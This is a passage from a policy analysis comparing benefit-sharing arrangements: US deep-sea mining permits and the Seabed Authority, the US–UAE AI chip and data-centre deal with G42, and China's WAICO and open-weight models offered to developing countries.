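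At least seven companies have filed about a dozen applications with NOAA since the order. Alberts and Alegría find that American applications and licences in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone cover about half as much seabed as the Authority has contracted out there in 25 years. Some of these claims overlap with sites the Authority has reserved to benefit developing countries, so an American permit could take away one of the few concrete benefits that survived the 1994 changes.

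No company has permission to mine yet. In July 2026, NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* page listed only two licences, both for exploration and both held by Lockheed Martin since 1984. In May NOAA certified The Metals Company's separate application to explore a second area, and conservation groups sued in September. The Center for Biological Diversity, one of the plaintiffs, says in *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) that the groups accuse the agency of keeping the relevant studies from the public.

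Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that NOAA expects to rule on the company's combined application by mid-December. NOAA will decide only whether to certify the application. An environmental review would still have to follow before the company could get a permit, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). The company hopes to complete the process in the first quarter of 2027.

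#### How other countries have responded

NOAA maintains that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, open to any country that shows reasonable regard for others. The Authority, the European Commission and some Chinese authorities dispute this. Since the country never ratified the convention, critics of the US position have to argue that the common heritage principle has become customary law and therefore binds the United States. Reagan, who had refused to sign the convention, relied on the same kind of argument in 1983 to claim the navigation rights it sets out.

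Forty-six countries have called for a halt or delay to deep-sea mining, mostly because of possible harm to ocean life and the lack of international rules, rather than to defend the sharing scheme. If they succeed, the Authority will have no mining revenue to distribute while the halt lasts.

The Authority has limited means of punishing a company that seeks a permit from the United States instead. It opened inquiries into whether the companies sponsored by Nauru and Tonga had broken their exploration contracts, but the companies brought cases against it at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. In July 2026 the tribunal ordered the Authority to give them the information they had asked for, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026). Threatening to cancel the contracts would also do little to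 deter a company that expected an American permit for some of the same seabed.

Other governments have more leverage. The convention requires its members not to recognise rights to minerals obtained outside its rules, and The Metals Company has tested processing its nodules at a smelter in Japan, which is a member. If Japan and other members refused to process or buy the metal, an American permit would be worth much less. But each would risk a quarrel with Washington by refusing, and might prefer to leave that to another country.

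### The unfinished rules on payments

Members of the Authority have still not agreed how much mining companies should pay or how to divide the money. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that they put off the mining rules again in July 2026. One royalty proposal, which economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled for the Authority, starts at 2% of the metal's value and later rises to 6%. African governments have objected that rates like these would leave each country with very little.

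A 6% royalty on a mine producing $1 billion of metal a year would raise $60 million, or about $350,000 for each of the 171 countries in the Authority if split equally. Even the 12% charge in the 1982 treaty would have given each country only about $700,000. The money could matter to a small island state if the Authority favoured its poorest members, but it would take a great many mines to approach what Pardo had in mind.

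Developing countries also have little room to ask for more. The 1994 agreement requires payments to stay within the range that mines on land pay. A company that finds the Authority's royalty too high may also soon be able to mine under an American permit without paying it. That option could lower what other countries receive even if few companies use it.

### Whether exit or cost defeated the promise

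There are two common explanations for why the original bargain failed. One is that the states with the technology could leave, so nobody could hold them to a promise they no longer liked. The other is that the 1982 terms were too expensive for any investor.

The possibility of exit explains the 1994 changes well. Developing countries had the votes to adopt the treaty and enough ratifications to bring it into force, but they could not make an industrial state join or a company invest. The developing countries gave up the terms that industrial states disliked most and kept those that placed little burden on them. The possibility of exit does not explain why the companies that had left the treaty system also mined nothing. In 1984, NOAA issued four exploration licences free of the Enterprise, the technology rules and the payments to the Authority. The holders gave up two of them in the 1990s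 and have never mined under the others.

The same history counts against the idea that the 1982 terms prevented mining. Companies with American licences were not bound by those terms, yet they did not mine either. Banks may have refused to finance mines on seabed that most countries said these companies had no right to, so the treaty could have deterred even companies outside it. But companies with contracts from the Authority have had widely recognised rights since 2001, under the much milder 1994 terms, and none has yet applied to mine. This is partly because the rules are unfinished, but exploration contracts also make it easy to wait. They run for 15 years, and the Authority can extend them by up to five years at a time if economic conditions do not justify mining.

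A simpler explanation for the lack of mining is that nodules have not been worth the cost of raising. The 1994 agreement already referred to "the prolonged delay in commercial deep seabed mining". Investors still seem cautious. In November 2026 a private company bid $6 million, or about 19 cents an acre, for exploration leases covering 31.5 million acres of American federal waters (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). These waters are outside the common heritage area and an exploration lease is only an early step, but the price is low for rights that involve no sharing with other countries.

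Many governments did refuse to join because the terms were too demanding. When the 1994 agreement eased them, Britain, Germany and most other industrial states joined, and they have stayed. The United States, which had the best alternative to the treaty, did not join, even though the new terms met most of Reagan's objections. Joining would require a two-thirds vote in the Senate, where opponents have argued that the country already enjoys the treaty's navigation rights and can mine under its own law.

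## The United Arab Emirates and American AI chips

Unlike seabed mining, advanced AI chips already earn large profits, and the United States controls who can buy them. In May 2025 it agreed to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE), an oil-rich federation of about 11 million people on the Persian Gulf, host a huge data-centre campus full of these chips. In return, the UAE agreed to invest in American data centres and cut its AI ties with China, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

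### Who would own and run the computers

The two countries' presidents unveiled the campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. It would cover 10 square miles and have 5 gigawatts of capacity, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build it. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42, and Microsoft has invested in it.

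Most of the computing power would go to American companies. Under the terms in the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), only "hyperscalers" (the largest American cloud companies) and other approved cloud providers can use it. American firms would operate the data centres and sell cloud services to the surrounding region, as nearly half the world's people live within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. The two governments would also tighten checks on who the customers are.

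The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster. G42's partners in the campus are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025). The official announcements are much clearer about who will run the machines than about who will own them. If American companies run most of them, the UAE gets income, fast local service and some capacity of its own, but little independent power. Chips that G42 buys for itself are closer to sharing power with the UAE.

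According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE must also invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States that are at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones. The agreement supports a pledge the UAE had made two months earlier to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

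### What the UAE has received so far

When the two governments announced the campus, MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* (2025) reported a plan to supply up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. According to other reports at the time, about a fifth of these would go to G42 and the rest to American companies. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Rand Corporation, estimated that the finished campus could run up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips (The National, 2025).

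Actual approvals began much lower. The figures below come from Microsoft, the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) and the Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

| Date | Recipient | Number of chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before September 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s | In the UAE |
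| September 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s | Licensed |
| November 2025 | G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s | Licensed |
| May 2026 | The UAE's "first batch" | Not given | Delivered |
| July 2026 | UAE government, G42, its cloud division Core42 and eight American companies | No stated limit | No licence needed |

Microsoft's numbers look larger than they are because one GB300 has the computing power of several A100s. G42's 35,000 chips were about a third of its yearly allotment under the reported plan, and the first batch arrived a year after the announcement. Since July 2026, G42 has been able to buy as many chips as Nvidia will sell it. This makes the original promise achievable, but there is no longer a licensed total to compare with it.

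The power supply is also at an early stage. The UAE's embassy, in *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, promises 500 megawatts in 2026, but Al Otaiba's statement and Reuters both give 200. In October 2026 El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the first 200 megawatts as nearly finished. Those 200 megawatts are 4% of the planned campus and, by Heim's estimate, could run about 100,000 B200s.

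Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' sources expect the UAE to spread the rest of the project across several sites and perhaps put some of it underground. G42 says work is going as planned. Even without the war, the full campus would strain the country's power supply, since it could use electricity equal to a quarter of current national demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

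Emirati investment is the hardest part to check. A pledge of $1.4 trillion over ten years comes to $140 billion a year, around a quarter of the UAE's annual output, and some of that money would probably have gone to the United States anyway. The starting point is also unclear, since the White House put Emirati direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023, while the July 2026 rule puts it at over $1 trillion. The larger figure probably includes shares and bonds held by Emirati state funds, which economists do not normally count as direct investment. The two countries signed more than 30 deals in the year to May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026), but the White House gave no schedule for the matching data centres and no method of measuring them.

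### What each side could get elsewhere

The deal creates a surplus if chips are worth more in Abu Dhabi than elsewhere, which depends largely on electricity. An American company that would have to wait years for a grid connection at home can start earning sooner if the UAE has power ready. If the company could get power just as quickly in the United States, the surplus would come mainly from Emirati money and Washington's political gains.

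The United States also gains considerable political benefits from the deal. The UAE hosts American troops, and the July 2026 rule credits it with a "key role" in the American campaign against Iran. Because this part of what the UAE offers in exchange for chips has nothing to do with AI, the deal is harder for other countries to copy.

Without the deal, the UAE could have turned to China for AI chips. China would have been a poor substitute, because Huawei produces far less AI computing power than Nvidia and has Chinese customers to supply first. The Chinese option was valuable to the UAE mainly because Washington wanted to close it off. G42 had already given up much of that option by 2024, when it was removing Chinese equipment and selling its investments in Chinese companies. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42, under security terms that the US and UAE governments helped shape.

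The UAE had to give up some of its bargaining power to get American chips. Al Otaiba now tells American audiences that the UAE is "not hedging". This reassures Washington that American technology is safe there, but it also makes a threat to return to Chinese suppliers less believable.

The United States can send its chips to other countries. In November 2025 it gave Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, the same 35,000-chip allowance as G42. A year later it approved 300,000 chips for Qatar, another wealthy, gas-rich Gulf state, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). American-owned data centres will get up to 200,000 of those, and Qatar's state AI company will get the rest. Nvidia's partners also plan to use more than 200,000 chips in Israel by 2030. Each new host makes the UAE easier to replace, though all of them are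 within range of Iranian missiles.

The UAE's investments in American AI companies are harder to replace. It has put money into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Microsoft and Silver Lake, an American private equity firm, have invested in G42, and EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) points out that both have influence in Washington and want G42 to keep its chips. A president who cut G42 off would hurt American investors too. But the UAE would lose more if the deal ended, since it can't get comparable chips in large numbers from anyone else.

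### What American policy offers other countries

The UAE could not have made this deal under the Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule, issued in January 2025, which sorted countries into three groups. The United States' 18 closest partners could buy chips fairly freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none. Every other country, including the UAE and Kenya, faced a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with more for governments and companies that accepted security conditions. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before it unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus.

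American regulations still require a licence to export the most advanced chips anywhere. But the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that controls exports, now enforces that requirement only for certain countries, including China, Russia and much of the Middle East, and for companies based in countries under arms embargoes. A buyer in Kenya therefore needs no licence in practice. The bureau could presumably enforce the requirement more widely by issuing new guidance.

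None of this makes much difference to a country with little money. Under the withdrawn rule, a Kenyan buyer could have imported about 1,700 chips a year without counting toward the national cap. At around $30,000 a chip, that would have cost about $50 million, not including a building, electricity or engineers. Kenya was unlikely to reach the cap, so it gained little when the cap ended.

#### The American AI Exports Program

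President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in July 2025. Groups of American companies propose complete packages that include chips, cloud services, AI models, security and applications in fields such as health care or farming. They name the countries they want to sell to and explain who would build, own and operate the data centres. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees, insurance and technical help.

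A poorer country could use a loan to get a hospital system or a small data centre without paying the full cost upfront. But it would have to repay the loan, and companies have little reason to propose a package for a country with few paying customers and unreliable electricity. To matter much, the programme would have to be far larger than the Export-Import Bank's earlier support for AI exports. The order also aims to reduce other countries' dependence on rival technology, so a government with a Chinese offer has a better chance of attracting American attention.

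#### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a group that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supplies that AI depends on, from minerals to finished chips. The UAE joined in January 2026. In November several members, including the UAE, signed a declaration in San Francisco about the technologies and infrastructure they regard as sensitive, and promised to protect them from theft and illicit transfer, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

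Pax Silica is mainly for countries that supply something AI needs. Japan makes chip materials, Australia mines critical minerals, and the Gulf states have capital and energy. India is the poorest of the countries The National lists at the signing, but it has a very large market and many engineers. A country with lithium or rare earths might negotiate its way in, but one that wants AI and has none of these inputs would get little from a promise to protect supply chains.

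### How dependence becomes leverage

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how states can use global networks as weapons. Networks such as finance and the internet tend to run through a few central companies, because users gain from joining the system everyone else uses. A government with legal authority over those companies can watch what passes through them (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging system that banks use for international payments. The United States got access to SWIFT's data to trace terrorist funding, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

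G42, the UAE's leading AI company, is testing the Common Operating Picture, which uses cryptography to show American partners in real time which American chips are running in the UAE and whether anyone unauthorised is using them. The system makes it safer for the United States to share chips, but it also lets the American government observe G42's computers.

How quickly the United States could cut off access depends on what it withdraws:

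- **Export licences:** Ending them stops new chips from arriving, while those already in Abu Dhabi keep working. They would fall behind as Nvidia released better ones.
- **Cloud services and AI models:** An American company can switch these off within hours, which leaves customers little time to find another supplier.
- **Updates and technical support:** Without these, a data centre would gradually become less secure and less able to run new models.

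The UAE has some protection because the machines are on its territory. It could seize them in a crisis, but it would lose future deliveries and the help of the American companies that know how to run them.

#### The deadline for G42

Under the July 2026 rule, G42 and Core42 will lose their licence-free status on 6 April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" or get new approval from the Commerce Department by then. The rule sets no such deadline for Emirati government agencies or for the eight American companies, which include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Washington could therefore restrict G42's access to chips while American companies in the UAE continued to receive them.

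Export control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause and did not know whether to take it seriously. It is unclear what would count as becoming an American company. G42 might only have to register in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake. Washington may want a chance to reconsider if problems arise, or something to trade for Emirati investment. EnterpriseAM also suggests that the administration may want a stake in G42, like the one it took in the chipmaker Intel.

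Complying would seriously hurt G42's business. It sells "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa, promising that they will keep legal control over their data. American courts can order American companies to hand over data held abroad, so an American G42 could no longer make that promise convincingly. Applying for renewal may be routine, but the UAE has already given up Chinese suppliers and begun a $30 billion project, so it would find it hard to refuse if Washington asked for more.

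#### Cases where access was cut

American companies have already withdrawn services from customers in friendly countries. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store data from mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. That case involved email and office software, but a company could cut off an AI service in the same way.

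Washington did not cut off a partner government to win a concession in either case, and the G42 clause is so far only a deadline. The United States has a reason to be careful, because other countries' dependence gives it leverage only while they accept that dependence. Farrell and Newman expect states that fear a chokepoint to look for ways around it. If Washington cut off the UAE over a minor quarrel, other buyers would have a stronger reason to pay more for Chinese chips, even slower ones.

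A change of government or of mood in Congress could also disrupt supplies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 and later returned. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* that the upheaval prompted Chuck Schumer, the leading Senate Democrat, to urge Congress to pass several bills tightening chip controls. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the deals with G42 and Humain rest on agreements between governments, so they should survive changes at Nvidia. Those agreements still depend on an administration that wants to keep them.

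### Objections to the deal

The oldest objection is that the chips will help China. Before 2025 the United States blocked large sales to the Gulf for this reason. The National (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied that inspectors could easily check whether the machines were still there, because AI hardware is "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase". He was probably right about smuggling from a large, closely watched campus, but a Chinese company would not need to move the chips if it could rent them remotely through a front company. Customer checks and G42's monitoring system address that risk better than inspections do, but the monitoring is still a pilot that G42 adopted voluntarily. The Commerce Department also made its November 2025 approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but did not publish them.

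Schumer objected to the campus itself because he thought it could undermine efforts to build AI in the United States. When chips are scarce, each one sent to Abu Dhabi may mean one fewer for an American data centre. In response, the administration points to the Emirati promise to finance equal capacity in the United States. That would fully answer Schumer's objection only if the money paid for data centres that nobody would otherwise have built. American companies were already investing heavily, so at least some of the Emirati money will probably replace other funding.

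The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) defends the exports on different grounds, as "compute diplomacy", in which Washington uses access to computing power to build alliances. If that is right, the United States might accept slightly less capacity at home in exchange for having much of the Middle East and Africa run on American technology. This is a reasonable trade as long as the partners stay loyal, and their dependence on American chips makes that more likely.

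Other critics point to the private interests of American officials. The families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff founded World Liberty Financial. In May 2025, two weeks before the presidents unveiled the campus, World Liberty announced that MGX, an Emirati investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, would use World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. In January 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that, four days before Trump took office, a company backed by Tahnoon had secretly agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million.

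The White House and World Liberty denied any connection with the chip deal, and Trump said his sons handled the business. *The New York Times* investigated the MGX investment in 2025 and found no evidence that anyone explicitly offered one deal in return for the other. The July 2026 rule nonetheless commits the Commerce Department to look favourably on export applications involving MGX. If private gain influenced the terms, the Emirates may have received more than the American national interest justified, and a later administration would have less reason to honour those terms.

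## China's offers to developing countries and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China makes too few advanced chips to offer anyone a campus like the one in Abu Dhabi. Instead, it offers developing countries training, joint projects and AI models that anyone can download. In July 2026 it founded an international body to coordinate this work, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). President Xi Jinping presented it as China's response to the Global South (developing countries), according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

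### What the founding agreement requires

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing WAICO on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where the organization will have its headquarters, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 12 August, China's foreign minister counted 38 founders. No G7 or European Union country is among them.

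Magliveras, a Greek professor of international law, goes through the WAICO agreement article by article (2026). WAICO deals only with civilian AI. It is supposed to match countries that need AI with suppliers, help train people, align members' rules and technical standards, and encourage open-source development. None of these functions obliges China or any other member to give a particular country chips, models or money.

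The clearest financial duty falls on members, who each owe an annual contribution. WAICO's Council will set the amounts, starting from the contribution classes countries already use to fund the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. It may also consider how poor a member is. A country that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and pay what it owes.

A member that felt cheated would have little recourse. Anna Sytnik notes in *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The intellectual majority") that the agreement provides for consultations over disputes but not compulsory arbitration. The mining companies sponsored by Nauru and Tonga could take the Seabed Authority to a tribunal, but Kenya would have no such option if its training places never materialised, and the agreement does not promise it any.

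#### Votes and money

Each member has one vote in the Council, which tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend, and 14 of them could pass a decision. Magliveras gives the number as 13, and warns that one vote might be enough if only three countries had joined, but each figure is correct only if a member who is present abstains.

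These rules give weaker members some protection. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European standards office in China, lists 37 members, 13 of them African. If all 37 voted, the African members could block any decision by voting together against it. But they could not make China contribute more than it wanted to, because China could leave.

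WAICO can also accept donations from governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves, and earn money from joint projects. Sytnik points out that the agreement sets no limit on one donor's share and requires no public register of gifts. China could therefore end up paying for most of WAICO's work, which would give the Secretariat in Shanghai good reason to listen to China whatever the vote count.

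The agreement takes effect after three countries ratify it. China was the first to do so, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as the date when both the agreement and the Russian decree accepting it take effect, so it is unclear whether a third country had ratified by then.

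### What China has offered, and how much has arrived

China's main offers in 2026 were these:

- **Training:** 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars for people from developing countries over five years.
- **Weather warnings:** access for 30 countries to MAZU, an AI system built by China's meteorological agency, according to Beijing Review's *Fair access and shared benefits* (2026).
- **Application centres:** joint centres for putting AI to use, run with regional organisations such as the African Union.
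- **Open-source AI:** a shared community for the BRICS countries, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, along with help in developing and applying language models. Xi proposed this at the BRICS summit in September.

Elijah Mwangi, a scholar in Nairobi who is sympathetic to China's approach, describes most of these offers in a column on allAfrica. There seems to be no public count of the training places filled or the centres opened so far. At WAICO's first meeting, held in Beijing in November, members were evidently still asking for the most expensive kinds of help. Iran called for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

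Veronika Blablová, one of three experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO is mostly a "container" for work China was already doing with individual countries. If so, members gain less by joining than the list suggests. But WAICO is only months old, and a five-year training programme could hardly have delivered much yet.

Even if China delivers all 5,000 training places, the programme is small. It would provide 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight for each of roughly 130 developing countries. At a guessed $10,000 per place, the programme would cost $50 million in total, about the price of 1,700 advanced chips. Training can be worth much more than it costs if trainees go on to teach others, but they will also need computing power, which most developing countries lack.

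### What China gets in return

China may expect to gain political support, customers and influence over standards from these offers, though none of them comes with an explicit demand.

The 38 founders are about a fifth of the UN's 193 members. Blablová expects WAICO to give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN. Michael Caster, of the free-speech organisation Article 19, says in the same CEIAS collection that China wants other governments to accept "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state should control its own digital space without interference over human rights. The 38 governments will not always vote together, and many of them probably agreed with China about this already, in which case China is rewarding support it would have had anyway.

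China also stands to gain commercially, because engineers who learn on Chinese models are more likely to build products with them, and their employers may later buy Chinese cloud services. Alicia García Herrero, the third contributor to the CEIAS collection, argues that cheap Chinese models also reduce what American companies can charge. But anyone can run a published model, so the company that made it cannot charge much either. She doubts that Chinese AI companies will earn enough this way to keep competing.

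Countries that adopt Chinese models may also adopt the standards that come with them. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that WAICO can shape how countries use AI without any formal authority. A ministry that builds its systems around a Chinese model will tend to adopt the technical formats and safety tests that suit that model, whether or not WAICO's Council votes on them. The models also make China's diplomacy credible. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's bid to lead on AI governance would get little attention without them.

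### Model weights that China cannot take back

The most valuable thing developing countries have received from China is probably the AI models published by Chinese companies, rather than anything from WAICO or the government. These companies have published the weights of their models for years, and anyone can download them without signing an agreement. Chatham House cites nearly one billion cumulative downloads of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Mwangi, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that Baidu, another large Chinese company, used to keep its models closed but has since published some of them.

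Once a country has a copy of a model, it can keep using it even if it quarrels with China, the government in Beijing changes or the company that made the model goes bankrupt. It can also adapt the model to its own languages and laws.

A downloaded model becomes outdated as newer ones are released. When Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it ranked third on the Vals Index, a comparison of AI models, behind two American ones. The gap is wider on other measures. Epoch AI, for example, estimated it at six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If a country downloaded a model that was six months behind and never replaced it, the country would be two and a half years behind after two years. That might not matter much for a clinic's translation service, but it would for a cyber defence agency facing attackers with newer models.

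Irrevocable release also carries a safety risk, because the developer cannot recall a faulty version that is already running on other people's machines. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into ignoring their safety rules than comparable Western ones.

#### Using the weights without a large data centre

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia B200 chip has about 190 gigabytes of memory, so eight chips would just hold the model, and 16 would leave enough room to serve users comfortably. At around $30,000 a chip, 16 would cost about $480,000, plus servers, electricity and staff. A ministry or university in Kenya could conceivably afford that, but a service for more than 50 million Kenyans would need far more chips.

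A country with less money has two other options. It can use a smaller model, such as some in the Qwen family, that runs on a single graphics card or a good laptop, and engineers can adapt it to a narrow job such as answering farmers' questions in Swahili. Or it can rent computers abroad to run a large model. Renting makes the country dependent on a foreign company again, but less so than with a closed model, because it can move the same weights to another company's servers if the first raises its prices or cuts it off.

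Published weights give a country permanent access to one generation of the technology but little help in building the next AI model, which takes far more compute, as well as know-how that the files do not contain. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard stays close behind because it keeps learning how to make what the leader makes, and publishing weights only partly enables that learning.

#### Whether the supply will last

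China can stop its companies from publishing new model weights, though it cannot recall those already released. In July 2026 the commerce ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*, which cites Reuters. The *Financial Times* reported on 21 July, four days after Xi's speech in Shanghai, that officials were considering a ban on foreign downloads of the best models' weights. Overseas customers could still access the models in other ways under such a ban, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

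Reuters could not verify the *Financial Times* report, and the ministry did not immediately comment, according to Entrepreneur's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs*. But export curbs would fit a country whose models are becoming good enough to be worth guarding. Developing countries would go from having permanent access to the weights to having access that China could revoke. China might also gain leverage, because it could ask for something in exchange if it decided which governments could download the weights, which it cannot do while they are available to everyone.

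### When a second offer helps a weaker country

In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) compare AI benefit sharing to foreign aid, as a contest for influence, and argue that it puts developing countries under greater strain as they choose allies and suppliers. They are more doubtful than many people that rivalry between the United States and China will help weaker countries by making each power compete for their support.

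Kenya has both options, since it signed the WAICO agreement and its companies can in practice buy American chips without a licence. Suppose a deal with American companies would create $20 million of value a year, and the two sides split the surplus evenly. The table adds a Chinese offer under different conditions. The figures are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

| Kenya's situation | Kenya without the American deal | Surplus from the American deal | Kenya's total |
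|---|---|---|---|
| No Chinese offer | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Chinese offer worth 2, and Kenya can accept both | 2 | 20 | 12 |
| Chinese offer worth 2, and Kenya must choose | 2 | 18 | 11 |
| Same, but Washington would withdraw other benefits worth 2 if Kenya chose China | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Chinese offer worth 12, and Kenya must choose | 12 | 8 | 16 |

If Kenya can accept both offers, it keeps the full value of the Chinese one, but American companies have no reason to improve theirs. If it has to choose, it can use the Chinese offer only as a bargaining chip, which gains it half as much. A threat of punishment can eliminate even that gain. The Chinese offer has a large effect on American terms only when it is a serious alternative, as in the last row, and a few training places a year are not a serious alternative.

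A country can still gain from having to choose if one power cares a great deal about keeping the other out. Suppose Washington would gain another 6 from an exclusive deal. The surplus in the third row would rise from 18 to 24, and Kenya would get 14, compared with 12 from accepting both offers. In this example, Kenya gains by agreeing to exclusivity whenever Washington values it more than Kenya values the Chinese offer. The UAE was in this position because Washington badly wanted to separate G42 from China. Washington has less to gain from keeping Kenya out of a Chinese seminar programme.

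#### Pressure to choose

Kazakhstan may be the first country to test how strictly the United States and China treat membership in both their groups. It joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply group, in June 2026 and became a founder of WAICO the following month. According to Sytnik, Washington has drafted but not issued a warning that countries in both could lose their place in the American group. Sytnik sits on a Russian expert council on BRICS, so she is not a neutral observer of American policy. Singapore, also in Pax Silica, is still considering its invitation to WAICO. India and the UAE have joined the American group and are not on SESEC's list of WAICO members.

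Earlier contests over aid give some support to both views. Diego Hernandez, in *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (2017), found that African countries with more Chinese aid received World Bank loans with fewer conditions. He thought the bank was trying to stay attractive to borrowers. In 1956, however, the United States and Britain withdrew an offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, partly because Egypt had bought arms from the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union later financed much of the dam, so Egypt still benefited from having a second donor, but only because that donor was willing to pay for a very large project.

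Neither power has offered most developing countries anything on that scale. A UN vote or a signature on a founding agreement is useful, but many countries can provide one, so neither power needs to offer any single country much. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that countries seek bargaining power through regional alliances or states with large markets, such as India. For example, African governments would be harder to replace if they negotiated together over market access, though the larger ones might do better alone.

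Kenya has not yet had to choose between the United States and China, so it can accept offers from both. Its strongest protection may be software that lets its hospitals and tax office switch between an American model and a downloaded Chinese one, so that a price rise or a threat from either side does less damage. Kenya can arrange this whether or not it remains in WAICO.

### What the United Nations has tried to raise

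A UN fund could spare countries from choosing between the two powers. Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai the day after the signing that he would soon present recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. He also said that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI training and skills, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

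Guterres had set a target of $3 billion for the fund at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. That is a tenth of the cost of Stargate UAE. Shared equally among about 130 developing countries, it would give each $23 million, enough to buy fewer than 800 advanced chips. He announced no pledges in Shanghai and asked governments to support both the fund and the network.

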